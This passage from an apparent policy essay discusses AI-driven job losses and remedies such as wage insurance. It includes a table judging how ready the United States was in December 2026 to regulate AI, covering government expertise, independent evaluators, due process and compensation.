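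Workers whom AI replaces are a much larger group, and slower progress would give them more time to adapt. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht argues that even a small amount of unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, especially if agents take the junior office jobs where people learn a profession. Amodei proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and training grants. If wage insurance covered half the loss, someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year. These measures would not slow AI, but they could keep anger about jobs from producing a law unrelated to safety.

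### Judging whether a country is ready

| Condition | What to look for | United States in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | Officials who can test a model and check a compute report without the developer's help | Partial: the NSA tests hacking ability, but nobody audits research compute |
| Independence from companies | Evaluators whom developers can neither choose nor dismiss | Missing, though California's AB 1 would provide it |
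| Due process | Published rules, written reasons and a quick appeal | Missing: the federal review framework is secret |
| A way to tighten and loosen limits | Legal power over research that officials can adjust within weeks | Missing for research, though SB 27 would create it in California |
| Compensation for those who lose | Money and programmes in place before the losses | Proposals only |

Public concern about AI is strong in the United States, but the government has very little of what it needs to act on that concern. Expertise will take longest to build, so Congress should fund it first, even if members cannot yet agree on a limit. Due process would be quickest to improve, since the administration could publish its review rules now.
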